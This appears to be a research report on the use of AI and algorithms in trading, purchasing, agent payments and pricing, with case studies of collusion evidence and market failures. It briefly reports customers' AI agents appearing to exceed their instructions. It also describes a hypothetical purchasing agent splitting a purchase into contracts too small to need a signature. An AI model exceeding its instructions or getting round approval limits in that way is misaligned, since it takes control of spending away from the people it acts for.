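When firms share an AI supplier, an outage or a faulty model update can disrupt many of them at once. But sharing a model doesn't necessarily make firms trade alike. Two banks can use the same model to summarise customer complaints without their portfolios becoming more similar. The model produces correlated trading only if it influences what firms buy and sell, and most of the agents in the 2026 survey only advise.

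AI systems could cause correlated selling even if they only give advice. If 50 fund managers ask the same model what a surprise inflation figure means, and all of them get advice to reduce risk, they could all sell at once. A rule requiring human approval would do little to prevent this, because each manager would have approved the sale. The surveys don't measure this effect, because their questions cover who makes the decision and not how similar the advice was.

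The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), published in November, says that from 18 March 2027 new rules will require regulated firms to tell the authorities which outside suppliers they materially depend on. These reports should give more complete information than the voluntary answers they replace, but they will not show what firms let a supplier's model decide.

### Trading firms

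The firms that trade fastest matter most in a sudden crash, but general surveys cover them only lightly. The best account of them is still the Bank of England's from 2025, based on conversations with contacts at principal trading firms (which trade with their own money) and at hedge funds that follow systematic strategies.

These firms have used statistical models for decades, moving from simple regressions to decision trees and, in some cases, neural networks. The models do best at narrow forecasting problems with plenty of good historical data, such as predicting the price of a share or a currency.

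The Bank of England reported that no technique had consistently beaten the others, and that the newer ones didn't reliably beat firms' existing strategies. Scarce data and unpredictable behaviour were holding autonomous strategies back, and firms had little reason to take on those problems for returns that were no better. Data are abundant for shares, currencies and exchange-traded derivatives, so one would expect autonomous strategies to appear in those markets first.

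The Bank found that these firms kept a "human in the loop", which a footnote explains as a concept that "captures building AI systems with human input". Someone who designs a model, sets its limits and leaves it to run unattended would seem to meet that definition, which is much weaker than human approval. The finding is good evidence that people still chose the rules, but it doesn't show whether they approved the trades.

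The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, supports Breeden's account that trading firms use autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk work, such as research, coding support and surveillance. Firms had trouble predicting what such systems would do, testing them properly and keeping them within limits in markets where relationships between prices can change quickly. The Bank's November record says that financial firms are "increasingly adopting" AI models and agents, but it gives no figures and doesn't single out trading.

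凤凰网 reports that four of the largest firms, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater, don't allow AI to decide trades on its own. The scope of this policy depends on what counts as deciding a trade. If a portfolio manager decides to sell £50 million of shares and an execution algorithm then makes 4,000 choices about how to carry out the sale, the firm can fairly say that a person decided the trade. The policy seems to exclude a language-model agent that picks its own investments, which is what most people would now mean by AI trading.

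*Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that traders expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while. Traders know the job well, but their view may be biased because their own jobs are at stake.

The evidence is consistent, but the regulators' reports draw heavily on what firms tell them, so three documents that agree may rest on many of the same conversations. Taken together, the evidence makes it quite unlikely that language-model agents were managing large amounts of money unsupervised in late 2026. It gives little indication of how long that will last. The Bank of England expects that firms may rely on such systems more directly once the systems start to beat older models in testing, and a firm that found one that did would have good reason not to disclose it.

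### Automated purchasing

Unlike banks, purchasing departments generally have no regulators who ask how they use AI, and many of the published figures about AI in purchasing come from companies that sell purchasing software. The more useful accounts describe particular systems at two very large retailers, although both had an interest in looking good.

*How Amazon Automated Work and Put Its People to Better Use* (Kantrowitz, 2020) describes an Amazon programme called "Hands off the Wheel". Staff in the retail business used to forecast demand, decide how much stock to order and negotiate terms with suppliers. Software gradually took over much of this routine work, and staff spent more time checking and improving the software. People still set the objectives and could step in, but a typical order no longer needed their approval.

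Amazon has also used learning algorithms for the ordering decision itself. In *Deep Inventory Management* (2022), Madeka, Torkkola and other Amazon researchers trained software to decide how many units of a product to buy at each review. This is hard because demand is uncertain, suppliers deliver late and customers may buy elsewhere if a product is out of stock. The researchers built a simulator from historical data so that the software could learn without placing real orders. They report that their best method beat standard approaches in simulation and in real deployments.

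This is further than most banks say they have gone, and a likely reason is that ordering mistakes usually do less harm. If the software orders too many kettles, Amazon can sell the extra ones at a discount. The loss is visible, fairly slow and mostly Amazon's own. The harm would spread further if the software wrongly stopped ordering from a small manufacturer that sold nearly everything it made through Amazon, because that manufacturer could run out of cash before anyone reviewed the decision.

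*How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (2022), by Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, describes Walmart's automated negotiation system. DeWitt worked in sourcing at Walmart. The company has more than 100,000 suppliers, too many for its buyers to negotiate with individually, so many of the smaller ones had signed standard terms. Walmart bought negotiating software from Pactum AI and tried it in Canada on 89 suppliers of goods and services that the company uses but doesn't resell, such as shopping carts and fleet services.

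The software negotiated by text chat. It could offer a supplier benefits such as a longer notice period before Walmart ended the contract, in return for a discount or more time to pay. Walmart's staff chose the suppliers and decided in advance which trade-offs were acceptable, so the software could bargain only within those limits.

Walmart's system reached a deal with 64% of the suppliers in the pilot, against a target of 20%, and took 11 days on average. Walmart saved an average of 1.5% on the spending involved and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days. After Walmart expanded the system to more countries, the share of suppliers reaching a deal rose to 68% and the average saving to 3%.

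These are good results for contracts that nobody had been negotiating, but they don't show that software bargains better than a skilled buyer. They are measured against standard terms, and some of those suppliers might have given a discount to anyone who asked. Not all of the saving is a gain for the economy, because a supplier that accepts a lower price earns less, and a small supplier that Walmart pays later has to find the cash in the meantime.

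Walmart's system also predates the current generation of language-model agents. Staff had already approved the possible trade-offs, so it had less freedom than the invented retailer's negotiating agent, which can write anything to suppliers and sign small contracts. Both firms have people handle the large contracts and software handle the small ones. This limits the damage from any single mistake, but not from the same mistake repeated across thousands of suppliers.

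### Agents that pay for their owners

In October 2026, several large US banks were blocking or restricting their customers' AI agents. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* reports that Morgan Stanley had blocked outside agents from its platforms and that Citi didn't let them log in to accounts or make transactions, though it allowed limited read-only access through approved providers. Bank of America was working with AI companies to make sure a person authorises any money leaving an account.

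The reports describe some agents contacting bank call centres or appearing to exceed their instructions, but they don't establish widespread unauthorised transfers or losses. Charles Schwab's chief executive said his firm was not blocking a high number of agents. Some customers had given agents their usernames and passwords, which can make it hard for a bank to tell the agent from the customer. If the agent then sends money to the wrong person, it isn't settled who should bear the loss.

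JPMorgan bars outside agents from customers' accounts. But according to *JPMorgan заблокировал сторонним ИИ-агентам доступ к счетам клиентов* (2026), it is piloting its own tool, Smart Cash, which forecasts cash flows and moves money automatically to earn a higher return. JPMorgan evidently accepts that software can move money without a person approving each transfer, as long as JPMorgan controls the software.

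Security is a good reason for that distinction, but profit may be another. In The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access*, Danny Lohrfink of the financial software company Wealth.com points out that banks profit from customers who leave cash in accounts paying little interest. An agent that always looked for the best rate would end that profit.

Companies are building ways for agents to pay within limits. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses digitally signed instructions called mandates. If the customer is present, they approve the exact basket and price. If they want the agent to buy something later, such as concert tickets when they go on sale, they sign a mandate in advance that can set a maximum price and other conditions. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe launched a rival system the same month, in which the agent gives the shop a payment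 token that works only for that shop and up to a set amount. In Britain, Legal 500 reports, applications to test AI products with the Financial Conduct Authority rose by about 50% in a year and included several pilots of payments by agents.

Limits of this kind are better than an instruction in a prompt because the payment system can block any transaction that breaks them. The agent can still make a bad purchase below the limit. With a cap of £200 per purchase, an agent that can make 50 purchases could spend £10,000, so a customer also needs a cap on the total.

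Even a well-designed cap protects only the customer who set it. Suppose two million people each let an agent move up to £5,000 between savings accounts to find a better rate. If the agents all read the same news about a struggling bank, they could move £10 billion out of it in an afternoon. Every transfer would be within its limit, and each customer would have had good reason to authorise it.

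## What price data show about deployed pricing systems

Because customers can see prices, economists can study pricing software even when firms decline to answer surveys. They have done so for petrol stations, online shops and rented flats. Prices or profit margins rose in several of these markets after firms adopted the software, though some fell. Most of the increases seem more likely to have come from strategies that people chose than from strategies that the software discovered.

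### Inferring the software from the prices

Outsiders can see a price change but not what caused it. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022) point out that researchers rarely know which firms use pricing software or when those firms started using it, so researchers have to infer adoption from changes in pricing patterns.

Even a list of adopters would not show whether pricing software weakens competition. A chain that has already decided to raise its margins may buy the software as part of that plan, so its margins would have risen anyway. If the software did cause the rise, it may have become better at identifying when customers would pay more, which can happen without weakening competition.

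Competition authorities worry about algorithmic collusion, in which software holds prices above the competitive level by rewarding and punishing rivals' prices, without any agreement between people. Learning algorithms have done this in simulated markets, but it is hard to recognise in a real one.

### Why instant matching removes the gain from a price cut

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each pays €1.50 a litre, charges €1.60 and sells 1,000 litres a day, so each earns €100 a day. One cuts its price to €1.58 for a day. While the other stays at €1.60, the cheaper station sells extra petrol at a rate of 500 litres a day.

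If the rival doesn't react until the next day, the cheaper station sells 1,500 litres at a margin of 8 cents a litre and earns €120. If the rival's software matches the cut within seconds, the station gains no customers, sells its usual 1,000 litres and earns €80. With these numbers, the cut pays only if the rival takes more than 12 hours to match it.

When both stations match price cuts immediately, neither has a reason to cut, and the price can stay at €1.60 indefinitely. A single line of code can match a price, so this requires no learning or communication. To a driver, it looks like fierce competition. But matching cuts only protects an existing high price. To raise the price from €1.60 to €1.65, one station has to go first and hope that the other follows.

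### German petrol stations

The best-known field study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), looked for German petrol stations whose behaviour changed abruptly. Stations in Germany must disclose their prices, so both researchers and rivals' software can track them. Clark and Ershov, who both worked on the study, describe its method in a 2023 article of the same name.

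They tracked four markers at each station: how many times a day it changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly its prices reacted to crude oil shocks and to local weather. For each marker, they used a standard statistical test for breaks to find the week when the pattern changed most sharply. They classed a station as an adopter if at least two markers broke within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, around the time suppliers began to market the software widely in Germany.

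Adopters may have differed from other stations in unobservable ways, so the researchers used an instrument, a variable that affects whether a station adopts but should not otherwise affect its margin. The instrument was the share of the brand's stations that had adopted, a proxy for support from headquarters, such as a subsidy for the software. A brand's decision to support the technology nationally should have little to do with local conditions around any one station.

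By this method, adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. The rise occurred only at stations with competitors nearby. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted. Clark and Ershov, summarising the version accepted by the journal, put that increase at almost 40% compared with markets where nobody adopted. A notice from MSI (2024) for a talk by Ershov gives 30%. A 2020 draft by Assad and her co-authors, which people still quote, gave 9% for adoption in general and 28% for two-station markets where both adopted. Given these differences, the estimate for markets where every station adopted should be no more precise than about a third. If a station's margin were 10 cents a litre, a 40% increase would add €2 to the cost of a 50-litre tank.

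The pattern matters more than the exact number because it suggests that the software weakened competition. Better forecasting should also help stations with no competitors and stations whose rivals have no software, but neither group seems to have benefited. After every station in a market had adopted the software, each became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately but no more likely to follow a price rise. Response speed was one of the markers used to identify adoption, which partly accounts for the faster responses but not for the difference between cuts and rises. That difference fits the example of the two stations.

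The instrument is more open to doubt. A brand that paid for software may have told its stations to aim for higher margins at the same time, and the method would then attribute the effect of that decision to the software. But such a decision would not easily explain why margins rose only where all the local rivals had adopted the software. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the software companies or petrol brands.

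Learning is also most plausible in this case. Suppliers advertise machine learning that adjusts prices based on past sales, and Harrington (2024) names one supplier, a2i Systems, as widely used in Germany. Suppliers also say that a large majority of adopters let the software run without human intervention. If this sales claim is even roughly true, the software changed thousands of prices a day without anyone approving them. The researchers couldn't see which product each station used, or whether neighbouring stations used the same one.

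Evidence from Germany suggests that making prices less flexible doesn't necessarily lower them. In April 2026 the country introduced a noon rule that restricts when petrol prices can change, and ZEW's *The 12 O'Clock Fuel Regulation* found that retail margins rose by 6 cents. The study compares prices in a 14-day window around the change, which is too short to show where margins would settle, and it tests a timing rule rather than pricing software.

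### Repricing software in online shops

Third-party sellers on Amazon often use repricing tools, which set a seller's price based on its rivals' prices. Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* found that after sellers started using these tools, their prices fell by about 17%, and prices in the markets they sold in fell by about 10%. These declines alone don't show that the software was good for shoppers.

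Companies that sell repricing tools responded to this problem by developing "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a price in the hope that competitors will follow. Suppose two sellers of the same phone case each use the rule "charge one cent less than the other, but never less than $13". Both prices soon fall to $13. At three in the morning, one seller's tool raises its price to $20. The other's tool moves to $19.99, and the slow undercutting starts again. A person might have stayed at $13 and taken every sale, but the rule always sets the price one cent below the competitor's when that price is above the $13 minimum.

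Musolff found that resetting works. It settles which seller raises its price first, which matching alone does not. Someone at a repricing company devised the resetting rule, since the tools generally don't learn. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) make this point in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* when they distinguish the tools from the software that landlords use. Nobody has measured how often sellers override the tools, because an overridden price looks like any other in the data.

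Prices can also rise without collusion. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) studied retailers that change prices at different speeds. In an earlier draft (2020), they examined allergy medicine prices at five large US online retailers and found that two could change prices weekly, one daily and two within the hour.

When one shop can reprice faster than its rival, both shops' prices can rise, as a small calculation shows. Suppose two shops sell similar tablets that cost them nothing, and each sells 12 − 2p + r thousand packets, where p is its own price and r is its rival's, both in dollars. If they set prices at the same time, each does best by charging $4. If they colluded perfectly, both would charge $6. Now suppose one shop has software that always picks its best response to the other's price, and the slower shop knows it. The slower shop expects its rival to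 respond to any price cut by cutting too, so a cut would win it fewer customers. Its best price rises to about $4.29, and the fast shop responds with about $4.07.

Both prices are higher and both shops earn more, although each still considers only its own profit. The fast shop gains more, with its profit rising from $32,000 to about $33,200, while the slow shop's rises by about $100. MacKay and Brown describe the same result in a letter to Britain's competition regulator. They write that the slower firms may give up competing on price because the fast firm has "outmaneuvered" them, not because they have agreed to anything. The algorithms in this model are fixed rules that react to rivals' prices. As with Musolff's sellers, the prices don't show how often staff stepped in.

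Pricing software can lead to lower prices when it also buys advertising. Sellers on Amazon bid for sponsored places in the search results, and Zhao and Berman, in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), modelled learning algorithms that choose both a price and a bid. They predicted that where shoppers find it hard to search, greater use of algorithms would be associated with lower prices, and Amazon data fitted the prediction. This could happen if the algorithms stop bidding each other up and sellers pass some of the savings on to shoppers. However, the evidence is a correlation in product prices, and it doesn't directly show that any deployed system learned to bid less.

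### Rental-pricing software

Landlords in the United States use software that recommends a rent for each flat. By the end of 2019, RealPage owned the products that more than 95% of adopters used. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that these products cover about 4.2 million flats, or roughly a fifth of those in buildings with at least five homes.

The rental study used annual rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019. Its adoption dates came from press releases, archived websites and managers' social media profiles, whereas those in the petrol study were guesswork. The aim was to find out whether the software helped each landlord respond faster to the market or recommended rents that suited all its users together.

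A recession helps to distinguish faster response from coordination, because landlords who respond faster should cut rents sooner and fill more flats, while landlords who coordinate should do the opposite. Between 2008 and 2010, adopters charged lower rents and had fewer empty flats than comparable landlords without the software. In the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they charged more and had more empty flats. So the software made rents more responsive, which benefited tenants during the recession.

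In neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same software, the software's users charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. This is evidence of coordination, because faster responses alone should move rents and occupancy in the same direction. The presence of a different company's software made no significant difference. Higher costs in those neighbourhoods could still explain the pattern, so Calder-Wang and Kim also built a model of how tenants choose flats.

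The model shows how much landlords could gain by setting rents together. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) reports two figures from an earlier version of the model. If one building raises its rent by 1%, it loses about 4.8% of its tenants, many of them to other buildings. If every building raises its rent by 1%, they lose only about 1.9%. In textbook theory, a profit-maximising landlord's markup, as a share of the rent, equals one divided by the percentage lost (4.8 or 1.9). A landlord pricing one building alone would set a markup of about 21%, while landlords pricing all the buildings together would set one of about 52%. No software controls a whole market, so the markup under real coordination would fall between the two.

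Calder-Wang and Kim then found that the rents fitted a model in which users of the same software maximise their joint profits better than one in which they maximise profits separately. They found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different software. They estimate that the average markup is $25 per flat per month higher under the joint model. They put the total at about $1.5 billion a year, though multiplying their rounded figures gives nearer $1.3 billion. This kind of test shows only which of two models fits better, and both could be wrong.

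Pooling rivals' data might also change rents without any coordination. In a preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two effects. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol go further in a theoretical paper summarised by Managerial Econ (2026), arguing that this kind of software should bring efficiency gains and not collusive overcharges. Part of their argument is that nearly full buildings compete less with each other, so there is less to gain from suppressing competition between them. For example, a block with only three of its 100 flats empty can't take many tenants from a neighbour who raises the rent. An article on PYMNTS uses this to explain why the $25 estimate is fairly small. The explanation is reasonable, but some of the $25 could still come from coordination.

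RealPage's software learns in the sense that it estimates demand from data. Outsiders don't know exactly how it turns those estimates into a recommended rent, including whether it uses the 4.8% that matters to one landlord or something closer to the 1.9% that matters to all of them. If it uses something closer to 1.9%, somebody could have designed it that way. The US Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024 and settled in November 2025, without resolving the economic question.

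Staff had more control here than at the petrol stations, at least formally. The property manager's screen offered two choices, "Accept Rates" and "Review Rates", and managers reportedly accepted 80 to 90% of recommendations. By the measure that regulators use in their surveys, this system has little autonomy because it only recommends rents. Yet if Calder-Wang and Kim are right, tenants paid more even though a person had approved most of the rents. Managers can catch a rent that is obviously wrong, but they are unlikely to notice one that is $25 too high.

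### Project Nessie

In September 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 17 states sued Amazon. In their complaint they described a pricing algorithm called Project Nessie, and a less redacted version released that November made more of the description public.

The FTC alleges that Amazon ran a test in 2010 to find out whether other online shops were tracking its prices, Entrepreneur reports. It also alleges that Amazon used an algorithm called Nessie to raise prices on products where rivals were likely to follow. If they did, Amazon kept the higher price, according to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC lawsuit makes new claims against Amazon*. In its complaint, the FTC puts Amazon's gain at more than $1 billion and alleges that the company switched Nessie on at least eight times between 2015 and 2019, turning it off when it expected scrutiny. In 2018 alone, Nessie set prices for items that shoppers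 viewed more than 400 million times, by the FTC's count (Fortune, 2023).

Amazon says this "grossly mischaracterizes" Nessie. Its spokesman told Fortune that the tool was meant to stop price matching from driving prices down to unsustainable levels, that it ran for a few years on a subset of products, and that Amazon scrapped it because it didn't work as intended. The FTC says Amazon described the tool only as paused, and that Amazon considered experiments in 2020 and 2021 to improve it.

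The FTC's and Amazon's accounts of Nessie differ mainly about its purpose. A tool that stops a downward spiral of price matching and a tool that lifts prices when rivals match could run on much the same code, as the phone-case sellers show. According to the FTC, Amazon used Nessie to reset prices on a very large scale, raising them first because it knew that other shops' software would follow. Neither side says that the algorithm came up with the idea. People decided what it was for and, by both accounts, when to stop using it.

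### Who chose the higher price?

When margins rise after a firm adopts software, the software may have learned to collude, or the firm may have used it to carry out a strategy that people already wanted. Resetting and Nessie fit the second explanation. A speed advantage is enough to explain the results for Brown and MacKay's retailers, so neither explanation is needed. RealPage's users could fit either, but a designer's choice about whose profits to maximise would explain the results without any learned collusion. German petrol is the only case here where learned collusion is a serious possibility, and even there an instruction to match every price cut would produce much of the same pattern.

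People have also coordinated to raise margins without sophisticated software. In Melbourne, six large petrol retailers shared price data through a private platform called Informed Sources. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* reports on a study of seven years of that data, which found that the retailers used the platform to coordinate and raised margins by about 30%. That is close to the German figure, so a rise of this size is very weak evidence of whether a person or an algorithm caused it.

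With access to the code, investigators could look for an instruction to match price cuts, or run the software against simulated rivals and watch how it responds. Timing could also help, because an algorithm that has to discover a strategy should take longer to raise prices than one programmed with it. But managers also take time to adjust their settings, so a slow rise would suggest learning without proving it.

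Customers pay the same whether a manager ordered the pricing strategy or the software learned it, but the remedy differs. A manager who ordered the strategy can cancel it if the firm is given a reason to. If the software learned it, the manager may see only healthy profits and not know there is a strategy to cancel. Competitors are unlikely to push the price down in either case. A firm that charges too much normally loses customers to them, but here their prices keep the overcharge in place.

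Staff sometimes disrupt an algorithm's pricing pattern by overriding it. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm? (2025)* describes a laboratory experiment in which people chose whether to let an algorithm set their prices. The algorithm colluded when it played against copies of itself. Many participants adopted it but repeatedly overrode it, and others undercut its prices, which discouraged further adoption. The researchers found only limited evidence that it raised prices overall. They think the real risk could be higher, because more firms would probably adopt such an algorithm if they believed it was collusive and profitable.

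## Failures in live systems and what stopped them

A trading system that goes wrong usually moves prices within minutes, whereas an overcharge of $25 a month can go unnoticed for years. Trading failures therefore help show whether firms can stop their software in time and whether the damage lasts. Regulators have investigated three in detail: the flash crash of 2010, Knight Capital's runaway orders in 2012 and a mistaken Citigroup sale in 2022. None did lasting damage to the wider market, but the firms' own controls worked much less well than that suggests.

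### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The seller, which the Los Angeles Times (2010) identified as the fund manager Waddell & Reed, wanted to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. It set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth more than $4 billion. E-minis are futures whose value follows the S&P 500 index. The seller could have sold them in one block, handed the sale to a broker or had a trader manage it, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. It chose an algorithm that sold contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

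That rule makes sense only if heavy trading means plenty of buyers, and on 6 May it didn't. Share indices had already fallen about 4%, partly because of worries about Greece, and buyers were scarce. High-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and resells within seconds, bought many of the contracts and resold them to one another. The regulators called this a "hot-potato" effect in a passage quoted by Mother Jones (2010). If the market traded 10,000 contracts in a minute, the algorithm would sell 900 in the next. If fast traders then resold the same contracts to one another until volume reached 20,000, it would sell 1,800, although no new buyer had arrived.

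The SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, written jointly with the US futures regulator, found that high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in one 14-second period but bought only about 200 on balance. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that between 2:32 and 2:45 that afternoon, longer-term investors sold a net 80,000 contracts and bought 50,000, leaving short-term traders and arbitrageurs to absorb the rest. Schapiro (2010), then head of the SEC, told the Senate that the Dow Jones index fell 573 points, or 5.5%, in five minutes.

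Researchers have argued about how far fast traders were to blame for the crash. *The Flash Crash*, a study by Kirilenko and others, used trading records to sort the day's roughly 15,000 E-mini traders by behaviour, and classed only 16 as high-frequency traders. It concluded that they didn't start the crash but made it worse by how they responded to the selling. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a futures regulator, Chilton (2010) also saw no single cause. He said that liquidity was already drying up, and that traders who profit from price gaps between markets carried the shock from futures to shares.

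Anyone watching a screen could see the fall, but regulators did not explain it until 30 September. A circuit breaker at the futures exchange halted the fall. At 2:45:28 the exchange stopped E-mini trades for five seconds, during which traders could enter, change or cancel orders but not complete a trade (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). Buyers came back and prices began to rise without anyone having to stop the seller's algorithm, which had set off the crash. The algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts by then and kept going until about 2:51, so it sold more than half of its order during the recovery.

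Trading firms' own safety controls worsened a separate crisis in individual shares. Many firms had set their systems to pause after unusually large price moves so that people could check for errors. Each pause protected the firm that used it, but together the pauses removed most of the buyers. Some sell orders then matched placeholder quotes, which dealers post at absurd prices they never expect to trade at. More than 20,000 trades were made at prices over 60% away from the shares' earlier values. The exchange's pause helped because it stopped both buying and selling, whereas when a firm stops only its own buying, everyone else can keep selling.

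Those who sold at the wrong moment bore the losses. Preliminary figures from the SEC and CFTC (2010) showed that almost 70% of trades between 2:40 and 3:00 were at a loss compared with the 2:40 price. According to the SEC, exchanges cancelled trades in 286 securities, but only those at least 60% away from that price, so someone who sold a share for $17 that had been worth $40 at 2:40 did not get it back.

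The effects of the crash fell far short of a lasting economic loss. The main indices closed about 3% down, a smaller loss than just before the plunge. Some people blamed the crash for thinner trading in the following months, and regulators introduced trading halts for single shares and banned the placeholder quotes.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, used an automatic router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The router could choose where to send them, but it was supposed to stop once it had filled the customer's order.

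*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an SEC order that Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, describes how a technician copied new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. The eighth still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned on the old code. Knight had also moved the function that stopped the old code once an order was filled, and had not retested it. When 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, it kept sending orders to the market long after those customer orders had been filled.

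In 45 minutes, Knight's router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

Knight had a chance to catch the fault before the market opened. From 8:01 a.m. an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old code by name, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the 9:30 opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. The limit wasn't connected to anything that could block an order, and the monitoring screen didn't display it.

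Knight's positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second during the failure, so a working $2 million limit would have stopped the router almost at once. Knight would have needed a somewhat higher limit because the account also held positions from other systems, but even a $100 million limit would have stopped the router in under a minute.

Staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run the old code too. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and the orders continued until staff stopped them.

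Knight lost more than $460 million. Its trades also distorted prices. In 37 stocks, prices moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. Some of the people who traded with Knight got bargains and others paid too much. The market was fine, but Knight was left short of capital, and its parent company merged with the trading firm GETCO the following July. Knight also agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under a rule on market access.

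Knight should have taken warning from a smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks left test data in a system after a weekend exercise. The desk quoted prices from that data on Monday and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it didn't ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. Losing its own money gives a firm a strong incentive to fix the fault responsible, but less incentive to look for others.

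### Citigroup's mistaken order, 2 May 2022

A person approved every step of Citigroup's mistaken sale, unlike the orders Knight's router sent. A London trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset risk from a client's trade. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion.

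A price feed was down, so the screen did not make the error obvious as it should have. The system gave each unit a price of −1, and the field that the trader checked therefore showed −58,000,000, close enough to the expected figure. A box then listed 711 warnings, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that a trader could override, then clicked "OK" on a last box that showed a total of roughly $196 billion.

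Automatic controls stopped most of the order, as the FCA's figures show.

| Stage | Orders left | Value left |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as the trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| After blocks that traders could not override | 291 | $196 billion |
| After the execution system rejected orders for closed markets or missing data | 284 | $189 billion |
| After automatic suspensions during trading | 42 | $24.6 billion |
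| Sold before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 orders | $1.4 billion |

The blocks applied to each order separately, at $2 billion or 200 million shares, so a basket of 291 orders could pass while adding up to $196 billion, just as the kettle buyer's agent could split its purchase into contracts too small to need a signature. Citigroup's New York desk had limited whole baskets since 2013, but the firm had never introduced that limit in London. Another control suspended trading in a share after its price moved by a set percentage. Citigroup had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% during the pandemic turmoil of March 2020 and hadn't reviewed it since.

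Citigroup probably avoided a far larger loss because its execution algorithm was slow. The algorithm was designed to spread the sale over the rest of the day, and in 14 minutes it sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received. This design was meant to get a good price for large orders, but it also gave people time to notice an error. An algorithm set to sell everything immediately would have given them almost no time.

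The order went out at 08:56, and an index of European shares excluding Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes. At 09:07 the trader looked at a risk report, which showed a fast-growing $800 million bet on falling prices when it should have shown a bet of about $1.1 billion on rising prices. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 09:10.

The people monitoring for such errors did worse. The usual team was on leave, and the desk covering for it received 284 alerts about oversized orders but didn't raise the alarm. It was busy making calls and reading the news to find out why the market had dropped. A second team emailed that desk at 09:31 and followed up four hours later.

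Share prices recovered within minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million and paid £27.8 million to the FCA and £33.9 million under the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). Investors who sold during the dip also lost money, but nobody has published how much.

Within two weeks, Citigroup had added a $4 billion limit on baskets in London. The limit would have stopped this order, but it would have allowed one for $3.9 billion, which is 67 times what the trader intended. A limit high enough to allow a bank's largest legitimate trades can't catch every serious mistake in its ordinary trades.

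### Forced selling in 2025 and 2026

The largest recent episode of automated selling did not require an error. On 10 October 2025, President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. Many traders had borrowed to buy, and the exchanges' software was authorised to close a customer's position without asking once the collateral ran too low. It closed more than $19 billion of positions in about a day, according to the data firm CoinGlass. Each forced sale pushed prices down and brought other borrowers closer to their limits.

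Crypto markets had no common circuit breaker, so the selling continued until the most indebted positions had been closed and buyers stepped in. Borrowers bore most of the losses. Some exchanges also closed profitable positions when the losing side couldn't pay, so even people who had bet correctly lost part of their gains. Bitcoin fell from above $120,000 to about $105,000 and recovered part of the loss within days. It then dropped below $90,000 in November, though it is hard to say how much the October selling contributed to that.

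AI had no obvious part in this cascade. Rule-based software that closes positions at a set level of collateral, together with heavy borrowing, is enough to explain it. Some traders may well have used AI to choose their positions, but an exchange would have closed those positions in the same way if a person had chosen them.

The Bank of England describes a similar mechanism in South Korean shares in 2026, involving funds that promise a multiple of the market's daily return. After a fall, such a fund holds too many shares relative to its investors' remaining money and must sell some, much like a fund whose lenders cap its borrowing. A fund that promises double the return and holds £200 million of shares must sell £10 million after a 5% fall, and every fund like it must sell too.

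In November 2026, shares in AI companies also fell sharply after the US midterm elections, and some hedge funds made the fall worse by selling to reduce their borrowing. The Bank of England found that little of the stress in either episode spread to other markets. The correlated behaviour in both episodes came from borrowing and published rules, which existed long before firms began to share AI models.

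### Zillow's home-buying business, 2021

Zillow, the American property website, bought homes directly from their owners, did light repairs and resold them. It based its offers on software estimates of what each home would fetch. Staff could inspect a home and change the offer before the company committed to buying, and each purchase took weeks. Zillow therefore had plenty of the kind of control that matters in a flash crash, because people had the time and the means to intervene.

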